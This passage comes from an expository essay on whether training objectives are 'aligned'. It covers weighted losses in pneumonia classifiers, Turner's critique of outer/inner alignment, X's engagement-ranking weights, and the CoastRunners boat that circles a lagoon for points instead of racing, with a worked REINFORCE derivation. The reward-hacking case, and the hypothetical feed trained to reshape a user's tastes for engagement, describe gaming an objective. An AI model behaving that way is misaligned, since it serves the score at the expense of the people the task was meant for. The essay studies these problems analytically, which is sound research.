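With $w = 1$, this is just $q$, so an unweighted network does best by outputting the true probability. Larger weights push the output up:

| True probability of pneumonia | Best output, w = 6.7 | Best output, w = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The right-hand column leads to the decisions a doctor with 99-to-1 priorities would want. At a true probability of 0.01, the expected harm of ignoring the X-ray (99 × 0.01) equals the expected harm of a false alarm (1 × 0.99), and the output crosses 0.5 at that point. But a patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia and one with a 50% chance now get almost the same output, so telling them apart reduces the network's loss only slightly.

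The weighted loss gives the network little incentive to distinguish patients with different risks. Suppose two equally large groups of patients have true pneumonia probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5. A network that cannot tell the groups apart does best by treating every patient as a 0.3. Learning to distinguish them lowers the average unweighted loss by 0.102, but the weighted loss by only 0.016, when the weights are scaled so that both losses are equal for a network that has learned only that 1 patient in 100 has pneumonia. Autor and colleagues scaled their weights on the same principle. They add that multiplying all the weights by a large number would not restore the incentive, because engineers would have to make the optimizer's steps correspondingly smaller.

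They therefore describe a classifier as doing two things, "learning" how likely each disease is from the image and "choosing" what to output given those likelihoods. Radiologists differ at both. One may catch more pneumonia than a colleague because she reads X-rays better, or because she raises the alarm at a lower level of suspicion. Chan and colleagues attribute 39% of the variation in radiologists' diagnostic decisions to skill. The weights in the loss are meant to set how suspicious an image must be before the network flags it, but they also affect how skilled the network becomes. Autor and colleagues stress that the split is an "as if" model, and that a network need not actually work in these two steps.

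This account of the mechanism is plausible but incomplete. A doctor with 99-to-1 priorities would treat the patients at 10% and at 50% the same way, so it is fine if telling them apart barely lowers the weighted loss. Some distinctions near the doctor's threshold also affect the weighted loss *more* than the unweighted loss. If the two groups have probabilities of 0.001 and 0.019, telling them apart lowers the weighted loss by 0.012 and the unweighted loss by 0.005. And since the researchers used the weighted loss to score both procedures, missing distinctions that barely affect it should barely worsen a network's score.

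The rest of the explanation must lie in how networks learn. Perhaps the visual features that separate a patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia from one with a 50% chance also help with patients near 1%, and the flatter weighted loss gives gradient descent less of a slope to follow towards those features. Autor and colleagues mention distortions in the loss surface, but their experiments compare scores and do not identify which features each network learned.

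Sampling noise may also contribute. Only about 190 of the roughly 64,000 training images show pneumonia, and with a 99-to-1 weighting they carry nearly a quarter of the total weight, so the quirks of a few images can have a large influence. Autor and colleagues consider a related statistical explanation, that unweighted estimates are generally more precise. They object that unweighted training should then perform better even without the later adjustment, and it doesn't. This objection isn't decisive, because an unadjusted network could estimate probabilities more precisely and still make the wrong decisions with them.

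The size of the effect also seems to depend on the number of possible diagnoses. In *Modeling Machine Learning*, the economists Caplin, Martin and Marx argue that the common belief that algorithms learn optimally to minimize their training loss "rests on a shaky foundation". Yet when they trained classifiers only to separate pneumonia from everything else, the effect was statistically significant but small.

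### Matching what people value, or producing it

An "aligned loss function" could mean that the loss matches what the designers value, with higher loss for errors they consider worse, or that training on it has the effect they want. Under the first meaning, the 99-to-1 loss is aligned with 99-to-1 priorities and the unweighted loss is not. Under the second, the unweighted loss is at least as good for all four diseases, provided that the adjustment follows training.

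Autor and colleagues prove the content match in general. Their theorem covers any "strictly proper" loss, meaning that the true probabilities are the best possible output. If engineers weight such a loss by people's utilities, the best output for each diagnosis is proportional to its expected utility, so picking the diagnosis with the highest output is what those people would want. In the terms of the cow detector example, the system with the highest $J$ also has the highest $U$ and the gap is zero, but training didn't produce that system.

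The paper defines two kinds of alignment, both in terms of effect. External alignment concerns people's expected utility, and internal alignment requires a loss function to produce the model that does best on that same loss function. The pneumonia classifiers trained with weights fell short on both, since another procedure beat them on utility and on their own loss. For an enlarged heart and infiltration, the experiment detected only the internal shortfall.

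These terms don't correspond to "outer" and "inner" alignment as Hubinger and colleagues introduced them in 2019. Autor and colleagues draw an analogy with that pair, but they use "inner" for the problem of choosing and "outer" for the problem of learning. In the 2019 usage, the outer question would be whether the 99-to-1 loss matches the intended goal, and it does. A reader who knew only the older definition could easily think that a remark about "outer" misalignment here meant the engineers had the wrong priorities.

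### Turner's chisel

The researcher Alex Turner would solve this problem by no longer calling loss functions aligned at all. Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, repeats a distinction he had drawn before between four uses of the word "loss":

- The physical loss is the computation that a machine carries out during training, such as the arithmetic a graphics processor performed on each batch of X-rays.
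- The mathematical loss is the idealized function, such as $-w_y \ln p_y$, about which people can prove theorems.
- People also speak of a loss function that "represents" a goal or is aligned with it, as when someone says that the 99-to-1 loss represents doctors' priorities.
- Finally, they speak of agents that care about achieving a low loss, which is a claim about a trained system's motives.

Turner would keep the physical and mathematical uses of "loss" and stop describing losses as representing goals. Anyone who says an agent cares about its loss should specify what the agent wants, because wanting a low number in a particular part of a computer's memory is different from wanting to make accurate predictions. He says he can imagine in detail how a loss could supply a series of updates that leave a network reasonably aligned with his goals, but he "cannot imagine" what it would mean for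 the loss itself to be aligned with them.

His argument rests on what a loss does during training, which is to determine how the network's parameters change. Turner therefore compares a loss function to a chisel. A sculptor judges a chisel by the statue it helps to make, and it doesn't have to look like the statue. Similarly, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. She doesn't value lifted paws in themselves, and if we read the treats as a description of her goal we would get the goal wrong. (Turner argues separately that trained systems are unlikely to make reward itself their target.)

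On this view, the idea that training produces whatever scores best is an approximation. Turner credits Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, with comparing it to Newtonian mechanics, and the more detailed picture of successive updates to quantum mechanics. The approximation fails in the X-ray experiments. It implies that training on the weighted loss should produce the network with the lowest weighted loss, but training on something else produced the lowest weighted losses.

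But the experiments support only part of Turner's case. He mainly argues against a strategy for building very capable agents, in which designers write an objective that would be safe for such an agent to pursue as hard as it could, then try to make the agent pursue it. He thinks both steps are extremely difficult and neither is necessary. One of his reasons is that the agent would search for plans that score well without being good. A pneumonia classifier doesn't search for plans, so its results have no bearing on how hard either step is.

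Hubinger has accepted some of this criticism. According to Turner, he wrote that the biggest mistake in the original terminology was the assumption that designers should first look for an aligned loss function and then aim for a model that optimizes it. Others still find the two terms useful, including Steven Byrnes, who uses them to sort failures by cause.

### Where the doctors' priorities went

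Someone who wants to keep the phrase "aligned loss function" can reply that both versions of the experiment use the doctors' priorities. The number 99 appears in the loss in one version and in the formula that adjusts the outputs in the other. It has to appear somewhere, since Autor and colleagues found that for pneumonia, networks with no weights at any stage did much worse on the weighted loss than networks trained with weights. As Turner's comparison of a loss to a chisel suggests, the loss doesn't have to resemble the intended result, but the designer still has to know what that result is.

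This reply shows that a content match matters, but it makes outer misalignment a property of the whole procedure instead of the loss function. The unweighted loss serves a doctor's priorities well with a 1% threshold but not with an ordinary 50% threshold, so we can't tell whether it suits her until we know how the network's outputs will be used. Similarly, the hospital's cost predictions were fine for planning a budget but bad for ranking patients.

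The unweighted loss rewards accurate probabilities, which the adjustment formula needs. If the labels had recorded the cost of treating each patient instead of the diagnosis, no later adjustment could have recovered the doctors' priorities. An engineer could therefore say that she intended the network to produce accurate probabilities and the complete system to make a cautious diagnosis, and that both matched her intentions. This makes ex post weighting a less extreme example than the dog's treats, where the rewarded behavior isn't part of what the trainer ultimately wants.

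Keeping the priorities out of the loss also makes them easier to change. If a hospital decides that 6.7 is a better ratio than 99, it can change one number in the formula and keep the network. After weighted training, it would have to undo the old weights first. Autor and colleagues show that, in theory, dividing each output by its weight and rescaling does this, turning 0.92 back into 0.1, but this correction cannot recover a distinction that the network never learned.

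The solution works here because the network outputs a probability for each of a short list of diagnoses. A policy that outputs only a button press in a game gives its designers nothing comparable to adjust, so they have to express their priorities in the reward or elsewhere in training.

### If the network had learned perfectly

A different reply is that the result depends on imperfect learning. If both networks had learned everything an X-ray can reveal, the weighted one would output $p^*$ and the unweighted one $q$, and the formula would turn $q$ into $p^*$. The diagnoses would then be identical, as Autor and colleagues agree. Under Hubinger's 2020 definition, which assumes perfect training and unlimited data, their experiment is therefore not evidence that the weighted loss is misaligned.

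Theoretical work supports this reply in the limit. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) gives conditions under which a reweighted loss still leads to the lowest total cost when some errors are more expensive than others. But practical training can be far from that limit. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied weights that are meant to make a classifier equally accurate on a common class and a rare one. With unlimited data, the best weight for the rare class is the ratio of the two frequencies. With less data, the best weight in their mathematical model is

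$$\tilde\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta}$$

where $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ are the frequencies of the rare and common classes, and $\delta$ is the number of input features divided by the number of training examples. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per feature, the formula gives 4 + 3 × 0.2/0.2 = 7, whereas the usual ratio is 4. An engineer who used the weight that is correct in principle would get a less balanced classifier than one who exaggerated it. And if a model has so many parameters that it can separate the training examples perfectly, earlier research suggests that weighting has no effect on what it finally learns.

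Weighting in training can also help, so the X-ray results don't justify a general rule against putting people's priorities into a loss. In *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, Kang and Mussmann (2026) gave each training example its own cost, based for instance on how strongly human annotators agreed about it. They measured what share of the total possible cost each classifier's errors incurred. Weighting the loss by these costs reduced that share by 14.5% for photos of injured turkeys but raised it by 6.6% for photos of wild and cultivated plants. It made almost no difference for online comments or blood pressure data. Weighting did help on the plant photos when they trained the whole network instead of just its final layer. They suggest that weighting works when the costs are predictable from the inputs, but they have not yet tested this directly.

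A more accurate training signal can also produce worse results in language models. Developers often train these models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human judges. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still make training arbitrarily slow. This happens when it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the language model is likely to produce, so gradient descent has almost no slope to follow. A less accurate reward model that spreads its scores out more can raise the true reward faster. In some of their experiments, training on such a proxy worked better than training on the true reward.

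The X-ray result still matters despite the reply, because all real training is imperfect. Training for longer wouldn't have helped much, since both procedures reached their best weighted losses within the first ten of 40 passes through the data.

But the reply is right about a difference between this case and the hospital's. Better learning should eventually solve the problem here, because a perfect learner with the 99-to-1 loss makes the diagnoses the doctors want. In the hospital's case it only makes the mistake more certain, because even a perfect cost predictor ranks Ben above Ana. So, despite Turner's advice, it is still worth asking whether a loss matches what people value, because the answer helps predict what more data and better optimizers will do. Turner grants that it is usually better to reward good outcomes and penalize bad ones, and that for a game like chess one should reward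 winning, but he denies that the reward must therefore be a complete statement of what the designers want.

The effect of a loss, by contrast, depends on more than the loss function. Razin and colleagues show that one language model may learn quickly from a reward model that another learns from slowly, and Stromberg and colleagues find that the right weight changes with the amount of data. If "aligned" means that training produces what people want, it describes a loss function together with a particular network, dataset and optimizer, as well as whatever happens to the outputs afterwards.

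## Social media feeds ranked by predicted engagement

The hospital wanted to find sick patients, and the X-ray experiments assumed the doctors wanted to catch pneumonia. Both goals were meant to roughly serve the patients' interests. But a social media company and its users often want different things, so we have to decide whose wishes count before we can say whether a feed's objective is misaligned.

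Like most large platforms, X (called Twitter until July 2023) ranks posts by predicted engagement, meaning the reactions it can count, such as likes, replies and time spent reading. Its "For You" feed is unusually well documented because X has published much of the code behind it.

### How a post gets its score

When someone opens the feed, X gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from strangers. A neural network then predicts how this person will react to each one. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the code X released in August 2026, counts about sixty predictions per post, most of them probabilities. X multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

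$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_k w_k\,\hat p_k(u,i)$$

Here $\hat p_k(u,i)$ is the predicted chance that user $u$ reacts to post $i$ in way $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight for that reaction. Posts with higher scores generally appear higher in the feed. X adjusts some scores after computing the sum. For example, it multiplies the score of a post from an account the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and it reduces the scores of an author's second and third posts so that one account doesn't fill the screen.

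The weights that X published on August 13, 2026 include 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link, −43.2 for pressing "not interested" and −234 for reporting the post, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). X added a note the next day, after some readers concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The note explains that each weight is multiplied by the predicted probability of each reaction, not by a count of past reactions, and that a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like.

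Suppose two accounts that Maya follows each publish a post. Post A shows someone's vegetable garden, and post B insults the party she votes for. The predicted chances below are made up, but the weights are X's from August.

| Reaction | Weight | Chance for A | Chance for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 2% |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% | 3% |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.05% | 0.1% |

Post A scores 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 5 − 0.0005 × 43.2 = 0.053. Post B scores 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 5 − 0.001 × 43.2 = 0.117, so Maya sees the insult first. She is five times as likely to like A as B and twice as likely to press "not interested" on B, but the 3% chance that she will reply to B outweighs both.

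Replies used to count for even more relative to likes. NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* reports that in the first figures, from March 31, 2023, a like was worth half a retweet and a reply 27 retweets, so a reply was worth 54 likes. Twitter later revised the weights to 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, a ratio of 27 to 1, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. By August 2026 the ratio was 10 to 1. These ratios are only roughly comparable, because the weights multiplied predictions from different models.

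Any such list of weights goes out of date quickly. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* (Knight First Amendment Institute), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes that Twitter stored the weights separately from its code because it changed them so often. By early December 2026, a like was worth 0.708 and "not interested" −55.72, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each release. X had also started to check for labels on posts that fish for replies. Those posts are supposed to lose all credit for predicted replies, but Mick couldn't confirm that the last switch needed for this was on. If an ordinary reply still counts for 5, B outscores A by 0.108 to 0.068 under the new weights.

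### What engagement ranking changed

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in shuffled order, without knowing which feed each tweet came from.

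The table gives the differences between the algorithm's feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations of the ratings in the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
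| Reader's view of those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |

By the usual standards of social science, the difference in anger is moderate and the others are small. Readers reported more of every emotion, including happiness, when reading the algorithm's choices. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier and less angry, because they thought pleasant feeds bring people back. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, readers did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm had picked.

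The engagement weights may not explain all of this. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin et al., 2025) reanalyzed the data using 376 participants, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. Elon Musk, who owned the company, appeared in 94 of their chronological feeds and 179 of their algorithmic ones. Accounts that posted agitating content gained visibility, as expected from the weights, but so did accounts that Musk had replied to or retweeted.

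### The posts people reply to

A feed could show people angrier posts than they ask for and still suit their deeper values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, tested this with 715 American users in September and October 2024. They described each user's values using a standard psychological scheme of 19 values, including tradition, caring, achievement and pleasure. They then used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from accounts the users followed, and estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the For You feed.

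They compared the two orderings with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if reversed and 0 if unrelated. Users' values had a correlation of 0.302 with the values in posts from the accounts they followed, but −0.150 with the values that the algorithm amplified. The algorithm most amplified posts about tradition, security and obeying rules, and gave less prominence to posts about caring and dependability.

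| Users' own values compared with | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

These correlations are weak, and the Republican one for amplification is close to zero. In a preregistered replication, the Republican correlation was slightly positive, at 0.037, and the Democratic one was −0.199.

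Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain much of the pattern. In their account, Democrats reply to posts they object to, the predictors learn this, and the heavy weight on replies then puts more such posts in their feeds. This is plausible, but the direct evidence is limited. The engagement data cover 961 reactions by 149 people, and only about 65 (6.8%) were replies. The study was also observational, and the researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

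The likes and reposts in the table, which made up over 90% of the reactions, suggest that people are less likely to engage with content they disagree with. Stanford News' *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* reported that the study found the opposite.

Better evidence that the weight on replies mattered comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. In a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier responded to the study by writing that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait". Bier said that X had since given predicted replies to friends' posts a 15-fold boost and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but gave no data. The code JOPR describes adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when two people follow each other, which quadruples the weight to 20.

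If the gardener and Maya follow each other, this bonus raises post A's score from 0.053 to 0.128, just above B's 0.117. The posts switch order even though every prediction about Maya stays the same.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues used participants' survey answers to build a third feed, made up of the collected tweets that each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's feed. But it may have reinforced people's existing views, because they tended to want tweets that agreed with them. This part of the study was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the preregistered comparisons.

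In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) re-ranked participants' X feeds by the same 19 values. In one experiment, the weights for 141 people came from a questionnaire about their values. In another, 250 people set the weights themselves and watched the feed change. They then saw the re-ranked feed beside the original, without labels, and had to say which was which. People could tell the feeds apart, though less easily when they had adjusted several values at once.

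Across 188 of these feeds, agreement with X's ranking averaged 0.06 on a scale where 0 means no relation. The two rankings put about 53% of pairs of posts in the same order, compared with 50% for a random shuffle. This shows that ranking by values makes a large difference that people can recognize, but not that they would be better off with the new feed or would keep using it.

Epstein told 404 Media that feeds in which people see only content aligned with their values would be "a very scary and dark reality". Epstein also guessed that many people would ask for variety if they stopped to think about it. That may be right, but none of the scheme's 19 values directly represents a wish to hear from the other side.

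Stated values have an advantage as a standard, since Maya fills in a questionnaire calmly and replies to an insult in a temper. But she can ask for thoughtful posts without having to read any, and she may describe the person she would like to be. Her values also differ from her reading preferences. If she values tolerance, she may reply to an intolerant post for that reason, yet the reply lowers the measured match between her behavior and her values. Milli and colleagues' question, whether she wants to see more tweets like this one, is more relevant to choosing what her feed should show.

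Some kinds of behavior match people's stated values better than others. Following, liking and reposting all matched them fairly well, so the 2024 results are a much stronger argument against giving replies a large weight than against learning from behavior in general. Some wishes, however, will not appear in clicks at all. *The Missing Link* gives the example of people who want fact-checked news but have no way to show a platform this through engagement.

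### Whose intent counts

If X wants only engagement, the formula matches its goal, so by the 2019 definition there is no outer misalignment, however much Maya dislikes her feed. The definition doesn't require the goal to be good, so software that picks the most gullible pensioners for a fraudster to phone could also be outer aligned.

Probably no company's intent is this simple. Epstein and colleagues describe user retention as the platforms' broader goal, with engagement as a way of learning what users value. If X wants Maya to be a regular user in five years, a formula that provokes her into replying today could be misaligned with X's own intent. Bier's account fits this reading, because X seems to have treated the angry replies as a fault and changed the weights. But a statement by a former executive in response to a critical study is not strong evidence of what X intended when it chose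 the old weights.

What counts as a solution also depends on whose intent or values are the standard. If the standard is X's intent and X wants engagement, better alignment techniques would only help it provoke Maya more efficiently. Her complaint is about what X wants, so the remedies are competition, regulation or a different feed. If the standard is Maya's values, the objective is misaligned even though it matches what X wanted. Epstein and colleagues measured this kind of mismatch without needing to know the company's private intentions.

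Using Maya's values as the standard would stretch "outer misalignment" to include ordinary conflicts of interest. *The Missing Link* describes the gap between what users want and what engagement ranking delivers as a principal-agent problem, the economists' term for trouble that arises when one party acts for another but has different aims. A single formula also has to serve everybody, and the weights that fail Maya may suit a neighbor who enjoys political arguments. If the standard is instead the good of society, a feed could satisfy the company and all its users but still fail by sorting those users into groups that never meet.

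These standards are all valid, but they apply to different questions. Since the term was coined for the designers' intentions, it is clearest to treat those as the default and name any other party. People can check a claim that a feed is outer misaligned only if they know whose wishes it is supposed to match, as in "The For You formula was misaligned with many users' stated values in 2024."

### The predictions, the formula and the company

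The predictors only forecast reactions. Nothing in the audits suggests that they do this badly, and if Maya really is six times as likely to reply to B, a more accurate predictor would leave the ranking unchanged. Like the hospital's cost predictions, these forecasts would also suit other uses, such as a feed that gave replies no weight.

The mismatch with Maya's wishes is in the ranking formula's weights. The usual definition of outer misalignment doesn't fit this case well because it concerns what training rewards, and the system described here doesn't train a network to maximize the weighted sum. X trains the predictors to be accurate and applies the formula afterwards, much as the X-ray researchers multiplied finished probabilities by 99, so inspecting the loss function alone wouldn't reveal the mismatch.

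The weights do go through something like a training process, though. Milli and colleagues note that platforms compare ranking algorithms in randomized tests on their users and look for the ones that improve retention. The engineers act as the optimizer, and retention is the objective. The term "outer misalignment" fits if we count this process as part of the training setup or extend the term to decision rules, but in both cases it describes more than a loss function.

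The company is an agent in the ordinary sense, or at least a group of agents. Its employees can foresee that people will reply to insults, discuss whether they mind, and change a weight. The predictors can't do any of this. The complete feed is harder to classify because it computes an explicit score for each candidate and selects the highest, so it arguably passes the 2019 test for internal search that a bottle cap fails. But engineers wrote both the score and the search, and the score is based only on Maya's predicted reactions to the post in front of her, not on what a month of such posts might do to her.

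### Training on long-run engagement

The feed's effect on Maya's tastes would influence its training if the company used reinforcement learning and rewarded the feed for her engagement over many weeks. Suppose the feed shows her one post a day. She reacts to 50% of gardening posts. At first she reacts to only 40% of political posts, but a week of them changes her tastes, and from then on she reacts to 80%.

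A feed rewarded for each day's reaction alone does best with gardening as long as her tastes stay as they are. Over $n$ days, where $n$ is at least seven, an unbroken run of political posts brings this many more reactions than gardening:

$$7(0.4)+(n-7)(0.8)-0.5n = 0.3n-2.8$$

This is negative up to day 9 and positive from day 10. Over 30 days, politics posts get 21.2 reactions and gardening posts get 15. If the reward covers a month, the policy that scores higher spends a week changing Maya so that she reacts more.

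Training would find that policy only if the posts cause a lasting change in people. The training data must include some users who received a week of political posts, or the optimizer has nothing to learn from. The optimizer must also be able to connect a reaction on day 20 with a post on day 3, which is difficult when so much else happens in between.

In a 2023 experiment, researchers randomly assigned nearly 5,000 Americans to a chronological or an algorithmic feed on X for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased people's engagement and moved some of their political opinions to the right, but switching the other way had no comparable effect (Science Media Centre Spain, *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*, 2026). One reason is that the algorithm led people to follow new accounts, especially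 those of political activists, and these accounts stayed in their feeds after they switched to the chronological one (Digital Content Next, *Algorithms alter political information flow on X feeds*, 2026).

The experiment doesn't show that the change of opinion caused the extra engagement, or that anyone selected the ranking for its effect on opinions. A feed can influence people as a side effect. Training on long-run engagement would also select *for* influence whenever influencing people increases engagement. Avoiding reinforcement learning wouldn't entirely remove this pressure, because engineers who test two feeds on users for a month and keep the one with more engagement would also choose the feed that shows Maya politics.

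A policy can influence people in this way without being an agent. It might show political posts to anyone whose history looks like Maya's, with no representation of what she will be like in a month. Training would have reinforced this behavior because it increased engagement. A system would be an agent in the sense used here if it predicted how several sequences of posts would change her and picked the sequence with the most engagement at the end.

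A system that plans and one with a fixed habit could behave identically with real users. Engineers could tell them apart by running each on simulated users whose tastes never change, and including that fact in the system's input. The system that plans should go back to showing gardening posts at once, while the one with a fixed habit would keep showing politics until further training removed the habit.

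For Maya, the mismatch is the same with either system, since a month-long reward favors changing her tastes whether or not the policy represents them. But the mismatch becomes harder to measure, because if her values shift along with her habits, she may say in a survey at the end of the month that the feed suits her perfectly. Anyone who uses her values as the standard has to record them before the feed starts and decide whether her later values should override them.

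## A racing boat that circles for points, and what reward does in training

X applies its ranking formula after training, but in reinforcement learning the reward usually shapes the policy itself. The best-known example of this going wrong is a boat in a racing game. The example is also a good test of whether a reward can be misaligned if the system it trains doesn't want the reward.

### The boat in the lagoon

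OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an experiment with CoastRunners, a boat racing game. Most people understand the aim as finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route rather than by progressing around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, so they included the game in an internal benchmark of how well reinforcement learning systems play racing games.

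The trained system found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It steered in a large circle, timed to hit the targets just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, it scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally.

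Some made-up numbers show how much this depends on the layout of the game. Suppose a run lasts 90 seconds and a boat that races well hits 30 targets. A circle through the lagoon takes 7.5 seconds and hits three targets, so a circling boat completes 12 circles and hits 36 targets, 20% more. If the targets took 10 seconds to reappear, the circling boat would complete only nine circles and hit 27 targets, so racing would score higher. The scoring rule is the same in both versions, so the rule alone doesn't determine whether the score is a good reward for a racing boat. This fits Hubinger's 2020 reply, which treated the environment as part of outer alignment, along with the loss function.

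The score also seems to work well enough for people, probably because they already want to win the race when they start playing. OpenAI suggested three ways a system might acquire that aim. It could imitate human players, most of whom would try to finish. People could rate its behavior during training, and OpenAI thought a very small amount of this feedback might have prevented the circling. The system could also train on many similar games and infer what they usually reward, although it might then learn that leaving the road hardly matters and apply this where it matters a great deal.

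### One step of training

OpenAI didn't say which algorithm trained the boat, but policy gradient methods are a common choice for this kind of task. Williams (1992) introduced the simplest, REINFORCE, in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*.

Suppose the boat makes a single choice in each run, to circle or to race. Let $\pi_\theta(a)$ be the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ takes action $a$, and let $r(a)$ be the reward for that action. The expected reward is

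$$J(\theta)=\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,r(a)$$

To increase it, we need its gradient, the direction in which small changes to the parameters raise $J$ fastest. Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\ln\pi$, we can write

$$\nabla J=\sum_a r(a)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(a)=\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,r(a)\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(a)$$

The last expression is an average over the actions the policy actually takes. The trainer can therefore estimate it by letting the policy play, without knowing how the game works. After each run, the algorithm applies

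$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,r(a)\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(a)$$

where $\alpha$, the learning rate, sets the size of the steps. Grosse and Ba, in *Policy Gradient*, a set of lecture slides, compare this with ordinary training on labeled examples. The two updates have the same form, except that the action the policy happened to take replaces the correct label, and the reward multiplies the step.

If the policy has a single parameter $z$, its preference for circling, the probability of circling is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. At $z = 0$, both actions have a probability of 0.5, and the derivative of $\ln p$ with respect to $z$ is $1-p$, which is also 0.5. If the boat circles, the reward is 3 and the learning rate is 0.1, then $z$ rises by 0.1 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the probability of circling rises to about 0.54.

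If the boat had raced instead, for a reward of 2, the preference for circling would have fallen by 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.10, and the probability of circling would have gone down to about 0.475. So racing also becomes more likely whenever the policy tries it. Circling wins in the long run because its steps are larger. The average step is

$$E[\Delta z]=\alpha\,p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{circle}}-r_{\text{race}})$$

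which is 0.1 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.025 at the start. If every step were average, the probability of circling would reach 0.9 after roughly 130 runs.

The reward is used only in the training update, where it scales the step. The policy takes the screen image as input and outputs action probabilities, without receiving the reward. If the game displays the score, the network receives those pixels as part of the image, but it has no access to the optimizer's calculations. After training, an engineer could delete the code that computes the reward and the boat would circle exactly as before.

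Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the average step, because only their difference appears in the formula. If we add 10 to each, the two possible steps become +0.65 and −0.60, and their average is still 0.025. The same is true with any number of actions, because the probabilities always add up to one:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,c\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(a)=c\,\nabla\sum_a\pi_\theta(a)=c\,\nabla 1=0$$

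Engineers use this to reduce noise. *REINFORCE Algorithms*, part of a 1996 survey of the field, includes a "reinforcement baseline" that the algorithm subtracts from each reward. With a baseline of 2.5, circling earns 0.5 and racing earns −0.5, and the step is +0.025 whether the boat circles or races. But the constant has to apply once per run, because a bonus for every second of play would favor longer runs and could change what the policy learns.

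### What Turner concludes from this

Turner judges a loss function by what it produces in training, and he applied the same idea to reward in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argued that deep reinforcement learning would not produce systems that intrinsically and primarily value their reward signal, and that a reward does not express how good an outcome is.

One of Turner's examples is a robot that puts trash in a can while a person presses a button to reward it. Each press strengthens tendencies such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. Even if the robot later learns that the button causes these changes, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because its training has never strengthened any thoughts about the button. A robot that cared about putting trash away could also foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons and leave the trash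 where it is.

The essay originally described reward as reinforcing the computations that led to it. Turner corrected this in November 2022 because it isn't true of policy gradients in general. At the boat's first step, for example, the probability of circling is 0.5, so the boat circles by chance. It has no existing tendency to circle for the reward to reinforce, but the update creates one. The corrected essay says that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations.

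Turner calls a system a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. The system need not represent reward explicitly. The boat prefers points without finishing to finishing with fewer points, but in training the points always came from the targets, so this preference doesn't show whether it is choosing points or targets. If we made the lagoon's targets worthless and put all the points on the finish line, without changing anything on the screen, the trained boat would keep circling and earn no points. It therefore doesn't reliably choose reward, and isn't a reward optimizer in Turner's sense.

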